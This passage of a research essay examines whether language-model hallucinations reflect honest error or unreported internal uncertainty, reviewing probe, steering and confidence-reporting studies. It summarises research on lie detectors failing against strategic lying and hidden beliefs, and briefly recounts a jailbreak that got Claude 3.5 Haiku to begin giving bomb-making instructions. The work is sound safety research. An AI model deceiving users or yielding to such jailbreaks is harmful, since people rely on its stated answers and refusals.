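KL(P ‖ M) is the sum of P(x) × log₂(P(x) / M(x)) over all possible outputs *x*. The result is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they have no outputs in common.

This example uses made-up numbers and treats all the other cities as one alternative. If blocking Obama's name cuts the probability of "Chicago" from 0.80 to 0.03, the divergence is about 0.52. If blocking Brenda Johnston's name cuts the probability of "Portland" from 0.09 to 0.07, the divergence is about 0.001. The model relied heavily on Obama's name and hardly at all on Johnston's.

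The researchers used the average divergence for correct answers as a cut-off. They called LLaMA's 1,406 errors above it "associated hallucinations" and the 7,381 others "unassociated hallucinations". They then tested how well several detectors could tell each kind of error from correct answers. For LLaMA, the AUROCs were:

| Information the detector used | Unassociated errors | Associated errors |
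|---|---|---|
| Activations at the last token | 0.93 | 0.69 |
| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.92 | 0.58 |
| Activations at the name | 0.91 | 0.65 |
| The person's monthly Wikipedia page views | 0.87 | 0.48 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.86 | 0.49 |

The most informative row is page views, which identified unassociated errors nearly as well as the probes did, even though they carry no information about what the model was doing. Among the least-viewed people, 94% of LLaMA's answers were unassociated errors. Among the most-viewed, 52% were correct, 34% were unassociated errors and 14% were associated errors. So about three in ten errors about the most-viewed people were associated errors, which are hard to detect.

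A detector that measured agreement among five answers to the same question also did worse on associated errors (AUROC 0.62) than on unassociated ones (0.84).

Cheang and his co-authors also tried to teach LLaMA to decline questions it would get wrong. They trained it on 1,000 questions that had produced unassociated errors, replacing the wrong answers with refusals, and on 1,000 questions it had answered correctly, leaving those answers unchanged. On new questions, it declined 82% of those that had produced unassociated errors but only 28% of those that had produced associated errors, about the same as the 29.5% it declined among questions it had previously answered correctly. In a separate run, they trained it to decline questions that had produced associated errors instead, and it declined only 33% of new questions of that kind.

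Part of this contrast comes from how the researchers sorted the errors. They defined unassociated errors by weak reliance on the name, so a probe that reads attention to the name was almost bound to find them. The sorting does not explain the poor results on associated errors as easily. When wrong answers relied on the name about as much as right ones did, most of the signal disappeared, which suggests that it had mostly reflected reliance on stored information. Some other signal must remain, because 0.69 is still clearly better than chance. The study covers only four kinds of fact about people, and larger models may separate true and false associations better.

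If these results hold more widely, "Portland" and "Chicago" should be judged differently. There is a detectable difference behind "Portland", which the model could report if that information can affect what it writes, but very little behind "Chicago". Cheang and his co-authors found that associated errors, like correct answers, came with output distributions concentrated on a few possibilities. A model that states such an error flatly is expressing roughly the confidence it has, so the error looks sincere.

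### Truth, uncertainty or recall

The same Obama and Johnston answers show why it is so easy to mistake one kind of signal for another:

| Answer | Is it true? | Does the model give it high probability? | Does it draw on stored information about the person? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obama, Honolulu | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Obama, Chicago | No | Yes | Yes |
| Johnston, Portland (wrong) | No | No | No |
| Johnston, Portland (a lucky guess) | Yes | No | No |

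If a test consists mostly of answers like Honolulu and the wrong Portland, a probe that detects any one of these properties will appear to detect all three. Chicago and the lucky guess are the useful cases because, in both, truth doesn't match the other two properties.

The best evidence that probes detect truth comes from questions about popular misconceptions. *Representation Engineering* (Zou, Phan and colleagues, 2023) used TruthfulQA, a multiple-choice test whose wrong options include often-repeated myths. A Llama 2 model with 70 billion parameters got 29.9% right when the researchers took its most probable option as its answer, and about 70% when they chose the option using a direction in its activations that they had linked to truthfulness. Because the myths are familiar, a signal for familiarity shouldn't have favoured the right option.

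They concluded that the low score came largely from dishonesty, but it could also have arisen because the probability of a sentence partly reflects how often people write it. A popular myth can therefore be likely text even if the model wouldn't endorse it. When the researchers asked the same model how truthful each option was, its score rose to 59.2%, so direct questioning recovered most of the supposedly hidden knowledge. The model was also judging answers it was given, which may be easier than avoiding a false association while writing its own.

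Liu, Casper and colleagues (2023) give a reason to think that probes often detect uncertainty. Other researchers had noticed that probes tended to be more accurate than models' answers. The 2023 study found that in many cases this was because the probes were better calibrated on answers the model was uncertain about. Some researchers had concluded from the difference in accuracy that models lie, but in these cases the probe hadn't uncovered a firm belief that contradicted the answer. Orgad's results fit this explanation well, since her probes easily recognised scattered answers and often did no better than output probabilities on unfamiliar tasks.

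Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad's experiments fit better with a signal for missing information. They wrote statements about invented cities, drugs and words, such as "The city of Staakess is located in Marbate." Probes trained only to separate true from false often confidently labelled these statements as one or the other. A probe trained with a third category, "neither", could tell the invented cases from both true and false statements, and it kept much of this ability on subjects it hadn't trained on. The probe might partly have been recognising odd-looking names, and the researchers say more checking is needed on whether their invented statements are good stand-ins for facts a model doesn't know.

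*Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* reports a similar signal in Qwen3.6-27B, a newer and larger model trained to reason before answering, where a probe could separate known from unknown subjects with an AUROC of 0.89. Separating known from unknown subjects is different from separating right answers from wrong ones, since a model can recognise Obama's name and still answer a question about him incorrectly.

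The evidence most strongly suggests that probes detect a mixture of uncertainty and missing information, with a weaker signal for truth. The first two are hard to separate in factual questions because they usually occur together. When Cheang's models drew little information from a person's name, their probabilities also spread over many answers. Either would count as internal uncertainty, but the honest replies would differ slightly. A model that registers only missing information could say "I don't know anything about this person", while one that registers a probability could add that Portland is its best guess but probably wrong.

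### The claim that deception features are active

Alexander claims on Astral Codex Ten that deception-related features are active during hallucination, which he takes to mean that the model fails a lie-detector test. If he's right, the model is doing something that it internally represents as deceiving, which goes further than leaving a doubt unreported.

This is probably based on *Representation Engineering*. Alexander discusses that paper at length in an earlier Astral Codex Ten post, *The Road To Honest AI*, and concludes that models are lying when they hallucinate, because the internal pattern representing honesty weakens.

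To find that pattern, Zou and his co-authors took true statements from Azaria and Mitchell's collection and instructed a model to be honest in one set of prompts and dishonest in another. They then looked for a direction in the activations that separated the two sets, and it separated new examples with over 90% accuracy. At each token, their lie detector sums the readings along this direction from the middle 20 layers.

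The evidence about hallucinations is much thinner. The paper says that the detector can identify "deliberate falsehoods, hallucinations, and the expression of misleading information", and it shows some examples. It doesn't report how often the detector fires on hallucinations or on true answers, and it leaves a full evaluation to later work.

One of their examples counts against the deception reading. The researchers asked a model what it would tell a teacher who had lost the class's grades, when its real grade was a D−. The model said it would admit to the D−, but the detector still gave a slight signal at the grade, where the model gave D a probability of 39.8% and C 37.3%. The researchers saw this as potential dishonesty, but the model could equally have been undecided between two words, as it is when it guesses a birthplace. The detector also fired when the model merely mentioned that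 it might be tempting to lie.

A researcher later rebuilt the detector on Mistral-7B and tested it more widely. Its readings differed clearly between questions about real things, such as the ingredients of a Caesar salad, and questions about made-up things, such as the ingredients of a "Grinmoss Potion". The difference was smaller when the questions sounded less like fantasy. So Alexander is right that a detector trained on lies can respond when a model makes something up.

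But the detector also fired when the model wrote a science fiction story on request or correct code. It fired strongly on a program to print "do as i say" ten times, but much less on one to print "hello world", a phrase that appears in many programming tutorials. It gave a normal reading when the model calculated how much was left after spending 3 of 10 dollars, but fired when a made-up word replaced "dollars". The model got these answers right and wasn't trying to mislead anyone.

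The researcher suggested that the detector fires when a model is doing something other than recalling facts. This would explain why it fires on both lies and hallucinations, since a model told to lie about the capital of France and a model with no information about Brenda Johnston both have to make up an answer. The suggestion doesn't explain why the detector also fired when the model answered "No" to a question about liking dogs, or why it mostly didn't fire when the model gave opinions. Still, it fits the results much better than the idea that the detector responds to deception.

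Labels such as "deception feature" can also mislead because a model may lie without activating the features that carry them. Researchers often use a sparse autoencoder to break a model's activations into thousands of features, then have software name each one from the text that activates it. Dietze (2025) used a game in which lying helped models win. The features labelled as deception rarely became active when the models lied strategically, and adjusting more than 100 of them didn't stop the lying.

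More recent lie detectors have similar trouble. In *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors*, von Klinski, Lapuschkin and colleagues (2026) tested eight probes on models playing characters who believe false things, such as conspiracy theorists. Many of the probes failed to flag the falsehoods reliably. In *Did you lie?*, Cooney (2026) trained 13 models to hold hidden beliefs that contradicted what they said. Detectors that read activations or output probabilities did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors can't support confident claims about what a model believes.

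It may also be hard to find suitable examples for testing deception detectors. Smith and Chughtai (2025), in *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs*, argue that researchers lack cases they can confidently label as deceptive or honest. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, had this problem when they collected lies from a range of models. Another language model, with access to the facts of each case, rechecked their labels and changed about a quarter of them.

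A fair test of Alexander's claim would compare hallucinations with lies, fiction and original reasoning, because the model makes something up or works something out in all four but deceives in only some. The researcher who rebuilt the detector took a step toward this by adding fiction to its training examples as honest text. The new version largely stopped firing on fiction, but it still fired on correct reasoning and code.

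## Whether the model uses the uncertainty a probe can read

A probe can often detect from a model's activations that an answer like "Portland" is unreliable, but it learned to do this from labels showing which answers were wrong, and the model never had those labels. The model's later layers process the same activations but may never use the pattern the probe found. That pattern could be a by-product of some other computation, with no effect on what the model writes.

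In an experiment from *Attention Deficits in Language Models* (2026), a model sometimes gave the wrong value from among several candidates. When it did, a simple probe on its last layer, just before the output, could still recover the right value 74% of the time.

### Four grades of access

People who say that a model "knows" it is guessing could mean any of four things:

1. Decodable: an outside probe can read the doubt from the activations.
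2. Causally used: the doubt affects what the model does, so changing it changes the answer, the wording or the decision to answer at all.
3. Reportable when asked: the model expresses the doubt if someone asks how sure it is.
4. Reported unasked: the model expresses the doubt in its original answer, for example by writing "Possibly Portland".

These don't strictly build on one another. A model might tell a user that it is unsure about Brenda Johnston because her name looks obscure when it rereads the question, without using any state it had when it answered. A model that reports its doubt without being asked isn't misreporting anything. The dispute is about doubt that is present in the model but missing from its original answer.

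The views differ on what counts as misreporting. On the broad definition used here, decodable doubt is enough, because the wording of a flat answer doesn't match the model's internal state. Marsili requires speakers to think that they disbelieve what they say. Doubt that nothing in the model uses can hardly meet that condition, so the model would at least have to use the doubt. It would be better evidence if the model also reported that doubt when asked.

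Defenders of the honest-mistake view can accept a successful probe, since people are sincere about false memories even when a brain scanner can distinguish them from true ones. They might even accept that the uncertainty affects what the model does, because many unconscious processes affect what people do. Their position becomes hard to hold if a model flatly answers "Portland" when asked where someone was born, then consistently says it doesn't know when asked neutrally. People who think sincerity doesn't apply to models wouldn't call any of this insincere, although an interpretationist would take the uncertainty seriously once it shaped a range of the model's choices.

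### What counts as use

Philosophers of cognitive science have long asked when a state inside a system represents something. Harding (2023), in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing*, turns their answers into tests for language models. A pattern of activations represents a property if it meets three criteria:

- Information: the activations carry information about the property.
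- Use: the system uses that information to perform its task.
- Misrepresentation: the activations could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

A successful probe establishes only the first. To test for use, an experimenter would reduce the information, leave the activations otherwise unchanged, and see whether the system got worse at its task. But nobody knows exactly how the later layers decode the information, so any one probe is only a stand-in for them. Harding therefore asks that the change *a* make every plausible, successful probe *g* less certain:

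H(g(a(h))) > H(g(h))

Here *h* is the original activation and H is entropy, which is higher when the probe's prediction is less certain. Leaving everything else unchanged is also hard, because the same activations carry information about many things. An edit that removes the information that "Brenda Johnston" is unfamiliar might also remove the information that it is a person's name.

The misrepresentation criterion matters for whether a model can be wrong about its own knowledge. *Use and usability* (2026) gives the example of someone wearing prisms over their eyes who reaches left for an object on the right. Their internal state carries as much information about the object's position as anyone else's, so the information alone gives no reason to call the state mistaken. Similarly, an activation can be a false signal of knowledge only if something in the model uses it as a signal of knowledge.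 *Representation in large language models* (2025) argues that a definition of representation doesn't need this criterion, but still requires the information to play a role in the system's behaviour.

The two main ways to intervene are ablation, which removes a signal, and steering, which adds to it or pushes it in the opposite direction. Probes and interventions both need controls. In a control task, experimenters train the probe on the same activations with meaningless labels. If it learns those almost as well as the real labels, its success with the real ones may reflect the probe's flexibility. For ablation and steering, the usual control is a random change of the same size, because almost any large enough change will alter an answer.

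In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used ablation to compare what a probe reads with what a model uses. They told Gemma-2-9B-Instruct to judge factual statements incorrectly and broke an existing truth probe down into features of the model's activations. They ranked the features by how closely each matched the probe, and separately by how much the model's choice between "True" and "False" depended on each. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

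Removing features that mattered most to both the probe and the model's answer flipped up to 27% of the model's answers. Removing features that mattered only to the probe flipped 6%, and removing random ones flipped 1%. So the probe did read something the model used, but most of its top features weren't the ones that mattered most to the answer. Removing the shared features didn't make the model more truthful. In a test on 800 statements, removing them changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and four from "False" to "True".

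### When the doubt appears

Orgad and her co-authors found some signals that are present before the first word of the answer, and these could make a model decline to answer. Other signals appear only with the answer itself, so they could at most prompt a qualification or a correction. If a model reasons in text first, doubt that arises late in the reasoning may still come early enough to affect the final answer.

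An uncertainty signal that arrives late may have to compete with pressure on the model to finish what it has started. Anthropic's *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model* (2025) describes a jailbreak that got Claude 3.5 Haiku to spell out "BOMB" and begin giving bomb-making instructions. Features that promote grammar and consistency kept it going, and it refused only after completing a sentence. Similar pressure might keep a model answering despite doubt about a birthplace, although the jailbreak example didn't test for doubt.

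Signals that appear after the answer can still affect the model's later decisions. In *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness* (Kumaran, 2026), models answered a question and later decided whether to show the answer to a user or replace it with "I don't know". In Gemma 3 and Gemma 4, the activations just after the answer predicted that decision before any prompt had mentioned the choice. Steering Gemma 4 with a direction drawn from those activations changed its decisions. The signal was more closely linked to whether the model would keep its answer than to whether the answer was right.

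### Known and unknown names

For a question about Brenda Johnston, a useful early signal would be whether the model recognises her name. In *Do I Know This Entity?*, Ferrando, Obeso and colleagues (2024) looked for such a signal in two Gemma 2 models. They asked the models about basketball players, films, cities and songs. They counted an item as known if the model got at least two facts about it right, and as unknown if the model got every fact wrong. They then used sparse autoencoders to find features that separated the two groups at the last token of the name. One feature became active for unknown names of all four types, including the misspelled "Michael Joordan" and a made-up player called Wilson Brown, and another became active for known names.

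These features affected whether the model answered. When the researchers strengthened the "unknown" feature, the smaller model declined nearly all of 100 questions about unknown things, and it could also decline a question about a famous basketball player. It normally declined to answer questions about Wilson Brown, but it invented details about him when the researchers strengthened the "known" feature.

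They strengthened the features by adding about twice the normal size of the model's activations at that point, so these results show how the model reacts to an abnormally strong signal. The removal test is more informative because it tests the signal at its ordinary strength. When they changed the model's weights so that it could no longer write to the "unknown" direction, the model declined far less often, so the signal must have been contributing to its refusals.

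The "unknown" feature also reduced attention to the name in later parts of the model, which use that attention to retrieve facts associated with the name. So the feature may work partly by interfering with recall, as well as by prompting a refusal. The researchers had found both features in the base model, before post-training, yet the features affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that post-training adapted an existing recognition signal to influence refusals.

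The signal had much less effect on what the model reported about itself. When the researchers asked, "Are you sure you know the player Wilson Brown? Answer yes or no", and repeated the question with other names, the model leaned towards "yes" even for unknown names. Steering shifted its answers in the expected direction, but only slightly. Because the model used the signal but could barely report it, the signal is weak evidence of insincerity.

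Ferrando and colleagues also found a feature whose activation before the answer differed between right and wrong answers, even when the model didn't decline to answer (AUROC 0.73). It responds to phrases like "remains under investigation" in ordinary text, so it looks like a signal of uncertainty. But this part of the study tested only whether the feature predicted errors, not whether the model used it.

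### Refusal by default in Claude 3.5 Haiku

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, traced how recognition affects answers in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small commercial model that Anthropic released in 2024. They built a more interpretable copy of parts of the model, used it to map which features influenced which others, then tested the map by changing features in the original.

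In conversations with a user, a group of "can't answer" features seems to be active by default, and features for unfamiliar names strengthen it. When the prompt mentions something familiar to the model, "known answer" features suppress the "can't answer" features, and the model answers. Asked which sport Michael Jordan plays, it replied "Basketball". Asked the same about Michael Batkin, an unfamiliar name, it replied that it couldn't find a record of him. When the researchers strengthened the "known answer" features, it named a seemingly random sport for Batkin, such as chess.

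This default depends on the conversational format, so the model may refuse or invent an answer about the same unfamiliar name. When the researchers gave it the bare text "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", it continued with "Pickleball" and described the game. The model was now completing a document, where guessing a sport is a reasonable way to continue.

Haiku would probably decline to say where Brenda Johnston was born. If this circuit works as described, Haiku's invented answers should more often be about names it half recognises. When the researchers asked for a paper by Andrej Karpathy, a well-known AI researcher, it named "ImageNet Classification with Deep Convolutional Neural Networks", a famous paper he didn't write. They asked the same about Josh Batson, one of the study's authors, and it replied that it had no reliable information. Several "known answer" features were active for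 Karpathy, although more weakly than for Jordan. When the researchers suppressed these features strongly enough, the model declined to name a paper.

The map is incomplete. Strengthening the "unknown name" features wasn't enough to make the model decline the question about Jordan. Most of the interesting effects required very strong changes. Lindsey and colleagues say their method gives satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they try, and that they chose their examples from the successes. The Karpathy case shows one way a hallucination can happen, but not how often it happens that way.

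### A false belief about one's own knowledge?

Anthropic calls the Karpathy error a "misfire" of the "known answer" circuit. By Harding's criteria, there is a good case that something in the model misrepresented what it knew. The "known answer" features are usually active on questions the model can answer, and their activity leads other features to allow an answer. Here they were active when the model had no correct answer to give, and suppressing them restored the refusal.

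But Harding's criteria apply to parts of a system. A faulty fuel gauge misrepresents how much petrol is in the tank, but the car doesn't have a false belief about it. To say that the model believed it knew a paper by Karpathy, we'd want the same signal to affect its other behavior, such as whether it looked the paper up or accepted a bet on the title.

What the features represent also matters. If they represent whether the model can answer, they were wrong about Karpathy, but if they represent whether a name is familiar, they were right. In that case, the fault lies in a connection through which the model treats familiarity as knowledge. People make a similar slip when they start to introduce someone they recognise and then can't remember the name.

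A defender of the misreporting view could point out that the features were weaker for Karpathy than for Jordan. The model's internal activity differed somewhat between the two questions, yet it answered both without a hedge. If the model consistently said yes when asked neutrally whether it could name a paper by Karpathy, that would fit a sincere false belief about its own knowledge. Mixed replies would suggest doubt that the original answer left out.

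Even if the model sincerely believed it knew some paper, that wouldn't make the title it gave sincere. Lindsey and his co-authors think that once the model had committed to answering, it made the most plausible guess it could. It could have wrongly believed it knew a paper and still been unsure which one to name.

### Whether confidence drives the decision to decline

In *Causal Evidence that Language Models use Confidence to Drive Behavior*, Kumaran, Daw and colleagues (2026) tested models' confidence in their answers rather than their recognition of a name. They gave models 1,000 multiple-choice questions with four options, then repeated the questions with a fifth option to decline. GPT-4o declined 56.6% of them. Its confidence in the first round predicted which questions it declined much better than question difficulty did, and it was equally likely to answer or decline when its confidence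 was about 77%.

The causal test used Gemma 3 27B. The researchers measured the difference between its activations on high-confidence and low-confidence questions, then added or subtracted that difference while the model answered new questions. The model declined 66.5% of questions under the strongest shift towards low confidence and 7.0% under the strongest shift towards high confidence. The shifts were at most 6% of the normal size of the activations, far smaller than those in the Gemma 2 study, so it's harder to dismiss the result as a reaction to an abnormal signal.

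The researchers may have changed more than confidence. They defined high-confidence questions by the gap between the model's probability for its best answer and its probability for declining, so the direction they added could partly represent "don't decline". Their statistical analysis attributes about two-thirds of the effect to shifts in confidence, but its measure of those shifts also includes the probability of declining.

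The signal also only weakly predicted which answers were right. When pushed towards low confidence, the model answered 33.5% of questions and got 59.2% of those right. When pushed towards high confidence, it answered 93% and got 53.7% of those right. Per 100 questions, that is about 30 more right answers from about 60 more attempts. The model could therefore answer about half of the questions it had been declining correctly, not much less than its success rate on those it had chosen to answer.

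Still, this is strong evidence that some form of doubt can affect what a model does when it has an easy way to act on it. The prompt offered a numbered option for declining and told the model "It's better to be safe than sorry". An ordinary question about someone's birthplace offers no such option. If the doubt is present in both cases but affects the answer only in the first, the model seems to be following the rules it is given, as a student does in an exam, rather than lacking doubt.

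### Features that predict errors without acting as doubt

An intervention can change a model's answers without acting on its doubt. *Hallucination-Induction, Not Calibration* tried to use recognition features to improve when Qwen3.6-27B declined to answer. Steering with the single best feature had no effect. Removing 200 features together had a much larger effect than removing random sets of the same size, and at first it looked like better calibration. But when another language model checked the answers, it found that wrong answers about supposedly known subjects had risen from 62% to 77%, and right answers had fallen from 8% to 0%. The change had made the model invent more. (With only 8% right to begin with, "known" was a generous label.)

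Features that predict errors often have little influence on them. In *From Error Prediction to Causal Influence*, Nourbakhsh, Danilov and colleagues (2026) studied two small Gemma 3 models on eight sets of multiple-choice questions. They first discarded features that seemed to track the format of the question or the order of the options. Changing the remaining features shifted the models' preferences more than changing random ones did, but rarely turned a wrong answer into a right one. The direction of the effect also varied when they reworded the prompt or reordered the options. If the models consistently used these features as a signal of doubt, the effect should be more stable.

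A feature may also predict errors because it reflects how inclined the model is to answer. *H-Neurons* (Gao, Chen et al., 2025) found that less than 0.1% of a model's neurons could predict whether it would hallucinate. Amplifying these neurons generally made models more likely to accept false premises, give up correct answers when challenged and follow harmful instructions. The researchers think the neurons reflect a general tendency to comply with requests. If so, a probe could use them to identify made-up answers even if the model did not represent any uncertainty.

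The prediction may not carry over from one subject to another. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, trained detectors on such neurons in six areas, including law, finance and science. The detectors averaged an AUROC of 0.78 in the area they were trained on but only 0.56 in a different one.

### Doubt with no route to the answer

A model might also have a usable signal that doesn't normally lead it to refuse. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, gave 11 models maths and programming questions that have no valid answer, such as the value of cot(−540°), which is undefined. The models often answered anyway, for example with 0. Yet before they wrote anything, a single direction in their activations separated impossible questions from answerable ones with an average AUROC of 0.94.

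Du and Hu compared the impossibility direction with the one that makes models refuse harmful requests. The two were almost unrelated, with an average cosine similarity of 0.09, where 1 would mean the same direction. But steering along the impossibility direction changed whether models recognised the problem in their replies. In the clearest cases, it changed their behaviour 33 to 52 percentage points more often than random directions did. Du and Hu call this a routing failure because the model has the signal but its trained way of refusing doesn't use it.

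If the same thing happens with birthplaces, a model could contain a signal that it has no information about Brenda Johnston and still answer "Portland", because nothing connects that signal to "I don't know". Its answer would misreport its internal state, but the model would be more like the split-brain patient whose speaking hemisphere never received the snow scene than like a student who decides to bluff.

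The evidence that models use this uncertainty is much weaker for factual questions. Du and Hu gave models such questions along with a passage that didn't contain the answer. In one model, steering at first seemed to have a 34-point effect, but this fell to 4 points once they excluded garbled replies.

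## What models say when asked how sure they are

The simplest way to check for doubt behind "Portland" is to ask the model how sure it is. Models' confidence ratings usually distinguish their right answers from their wrong ones better than chance, so models can often express some doubt that their original answer left out. But a rating given afterwards may not describe the state that produced the answer, and a user who gets an answer with no stated doubt may never ask how sure the model is.

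### Rating an answer and predicting one

In *Language Models (Mostly) Know What They Know*, Kadavath, Conerly and colleagues (2022) tested two kinds of self-assessment on models with up to 52 billion parameters, mostly without post-training.

For the first kind, the model answered a question, then saw the question again with its own answer and had to label that answer (A) true or (B) false. The probability it gave to "(A)" is called P(True). Without examples in the prompt, typical answers got a P(True) near 50%, which gives a user very little information. With 20 worked examples, P(True) was reasonably well calibrated.

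The ratings also improved when the model saw five of its own attempts before judging one of them. This doesn't necessarily show self-knowledge, because anyone who reads the attempts can see that the model is guessing if they disagree, as when it gives Brenda Johnston's birthplace as Portland, Chicago, London, Salem and Portland.

Models of every size were better at judging smaller models' answers than their own. Kadavath and colleagues also note that a model usually has no explicit way to tell whether it wrote a given text. So P(True) may measure how well a model judges any answer, whoever wrote it.

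The other measure, P(IK), is the model's estimate, from the question alone, of the probability that "I know" the answer. The researchers collected 30 of the model's answers to each of many trivia questions, then added an extra output to the model and trained it to predict the share that were correct. On new trivia questions, its predictions reached an AUROC of 0.86. The same model also predicted well on arithmetic (0.93), but much less well on writing Python functions (0.69), maths word problems (0.62) and story completion (0.61).

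P(IK), the model's estimate of the probability that it knows the answer, rose when the researchers supplied relevant information. It was 18% when they asked which state's rodeo hall of fame dates from 2013, and 78% when they put a Wikipedia article about the Idaho Rodeo Hall of Fame before the question, even though they had trained the model to estimate P(IK) only on questions without added text.

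But P(IK) might mostly reflect how hard a question is for any model. To check this, Kadavath et al. compared two models of the same size and design, trained on different text, using only questions that one model got right and the other got wrong. Model A's average P(IK) was 0.46 on the questions only it got right and 0.41 on those only model B got right. Model B's average was 0.48 on the questions only it got right and 0.41 on model A's. P(IK) therefore partly reflected what each model in particular knew, but a good measure of that knowledge would have shown a much larger gap between the two groups of questions.

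P(IK) is also closer to a probe than to a model's written answer, because it comes from an output that the researchers added and trained. They tried having the model write a percentage instead, but saw no major gains in early experiments and didn't pursue it.

### Asking for a number

Chat models can now state their confidence as a percentage without special training. Researchers use these percentages widely, partly because they can't get token probabilities from many commercial models.

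A model's stated confidence can be a surprisingly good guide to whether its answer is right. In *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models*, Meyer, Rossi and colleagues (2026) asked models from two families 100 trivia questions and had them rate their confidence in each answer. After the researchers corrected mistakes in the answer key, the ratings separated right answers from wrong ones with AUROCs of 0.96 and 0.94. However, the two models made only nine and eight errors, so a few unusual cases could change these figures a lot. Rewording the confidence question, with the same meaning and about the same answers, changed the ratings by 0.04 to 0.08 on average. If a user had accepted only answers rated 0.8 or higher, the rewording would have reversed 4% to 9% of the decisions to accept or reject an answer.

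Larger comparisons are less encouraging. *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models* (2026) covers 30 models and finds that their stated confidence in each answer is, on average, only weakly related to their internal confidence. The relationship was stronger on easier questions. Prompts that encouraged a confident attitude raised stated confidence without bringing it closer to internal confidence. The study describes stated confidence as a "lossy channel", which can preserve how a model's answers rank by confidence but lose how confident it is in each.

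A model that gives 98% confidence for Honolulu and 85% for Portland has ranked the two answers correctly. But 85% is still much too high if the model would name another city nine times out of ten.

*Internal, Verbalised, and Perceived Confidence in Multilingual LLMs* (Terranova, Birch and Ross, 2026) compared four ways of measuring confidence on multiple-choice questions in seven languages. Token probabilities were the best calibrated, followed by agreement among repeated answers, confidence expressed in ordinary words, and finally stated percentages. So a model's confidence may become less accurate when the model turns an internal signal into a number.

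The two comparisons seem to disagree about instruction tuning, the part of post-training that teaches models to follow requests. Terranova and colleagues found that it consistently improved the calibration of stated confidence, while the study of 30 models found that tuned models often reported higher confidence and were worse calibrated. The two studies used different models and tasks, so tuning may not always move stated confidence in the same direction.

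### When nobody asks

Most of the dispute about sincerity concerns the original answer, before anyone asks for a rating. *Can Large Language Models Faithfully Express Their Intrinsic Uncertainty in Words?* measures how well the wording of such answers matches the model's confidence. For each answer, the researchers generate 20 more answers to the same question, and another language model counts how many contradict the original.

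Suppose a model writes "She was born in Portland", and 16 of the 20 further answers name other places. The model's confidence in Portland is 0.2. If the sentence sounds completely certain, its faithfulness is also 0.2.

If the model had written "Possibly Portland, but I'm not sure", and a reader would take that to mean 0.3, its faithfulness would be 0.9.

A simple average of these scores would be misleadingly high for a model that never hedged but was confident about most of its answers. The researchers therefore sort answers into ten bands of confidence and weight each band equally. A model that never hedges then scores about 0.5, because the faithfulness of an unhedged answer equals the model's confidence in it, and confidence averages 0.5 across the bands.

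Without special instructions, five Gemini and GPT models scored between 0.52 and 0.57 on two sets of factual questions. None of them hedged, even though the highest average confidence of any model on the harder set was about 0.8. When the researchers asked the models to hedge if they were uncertain, the best score rose to 0.70, but the models often hedged answers they gave consistently and stated inconsistent ones without any doubt.

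These models date from 2024 or earlier. *MetaFaith* (Liu, Yona and colleagues, 2025) repeated the exercise with 16 somewhat newer models and ten sets of questions, including maths and science. Without instructions to express uncertainty, the models' average scores ranged from 0.36 to 0.54. The best of several simple prompts for each set raised them to between 0.50 and 0.62. According to Yona and colleagues, leading models in 2026 still typically score between 0.5 and 0.7.

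Liu and colleagues got better results by having another language model write instructions that described the assistant as highly aware of its own uncertainty and suggested hedging phrases. These instructions raised average scores by up to 0.30 over using no instructions, mostly without reducing accuracy. Human judges preferred the resulting answers 83% of the time over answers to prompts that simply asked for hedging.

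Part of this gain came from encouraging the model to hedge. On PopQA, a set of questions that includes many obscure subjects, GPT-4o-mini scored 0.57 when simply asked to express uncertainty. It scored 0.68 or 0.69, depending on which model wrote the instructions, when they suggested phrases but didn't mention self-awareness. It scored 0.75 with the full instructions.

A model could score 0.75 even if its wording didn't track its confidence at all. If it worded every answer to convey a confidence of 0.5, its wording would differ from its confidence by an average of 0.25 across the ten bands, which gives a score of 0.75. A high score could therefore come partly from moderate hedging in every answer, and human judges might prefer cautious wording for reasons unrelated to faithfulness.

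The correlation between wording and confidence is a better guide. When Liu and her co-authors compared averages across the simpler prompts and question sets, the correlation was 0.23 or lower in 14 of the 16 models. In their unprompted answers, those models still usually wrote with almost complete certainty even when their repeated answers disagreed, which is a clear case of unreported uncertainty.

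Training may connect a model's wording to its uncertainty more reliably than prompting does. In *Teaching Language Models to Faithfully Express their Uncertainty* (2025), Eikema, Ilia and colleagues added hedges to a model's sampled answers and trained the model on the result. It learned to express uncertainty more faithfully without changing how often it gave each answer. If that works on new questions, the model must have some information, as it answers, about how much its answers would vary. That information could be a simple clue, such as a rare name, but even that would make some of its confident wording avoidable.

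### What better reporting can't catch

Even a model whose wording perfectly matched its internal confidence would state some falsehoods without hedging. The number would depend on how well that confidence separates right answers from wrong ones.

Most of the AUROCs that Yona and colleagues reviewed were between 0.70 and 0.85. One method in their review averaged 0.79 across 30 combinations of models and tasks. GPT-4 reached 0.79 at best on medical questions, and GPT-4o-mini reached only 0.68 to 0.72 when writing biographies.

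Their simulation of a well-calibrated model with an AUROC of 0.71 is easier to understand as counts. Out of every 100 questions, the model gets 75 right and 25 wrong. To get the number of wrong answers down to five, it has to decline every question on which its confidence falls below a certain level:

| | Right answers | Wrong answers | Declined |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers everything | 75 | 25 | 0 |
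| Declines when less confident | 36 | 5 | 59 |

The model has given up 39 of its right answers (52%) to avoid 20 wrong ones. The 5% target is a share of all the questions, including those it declined, so about one in eight of the 41 answers it still gives is wrong.

These figures support both sides. The model had lower confidence in the 20 errors it avoided, so stating them all flatly would have left out some doubt, though in some cases only a little. It had more confidence in the remaining five errors than in over half of its right answers. Those five look like sincere errors, because a model that reported its confidence faithfully would still have stated them more firmly than many truths. The simulation shows why a model could sometimes be confidently wrong even after a developer fixed every misreport, but it doesn't show how common each kind of error is in real models.

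With faithful wording, the model could keep the 39 right answers and hedge them, though users would have to spend time checking them.

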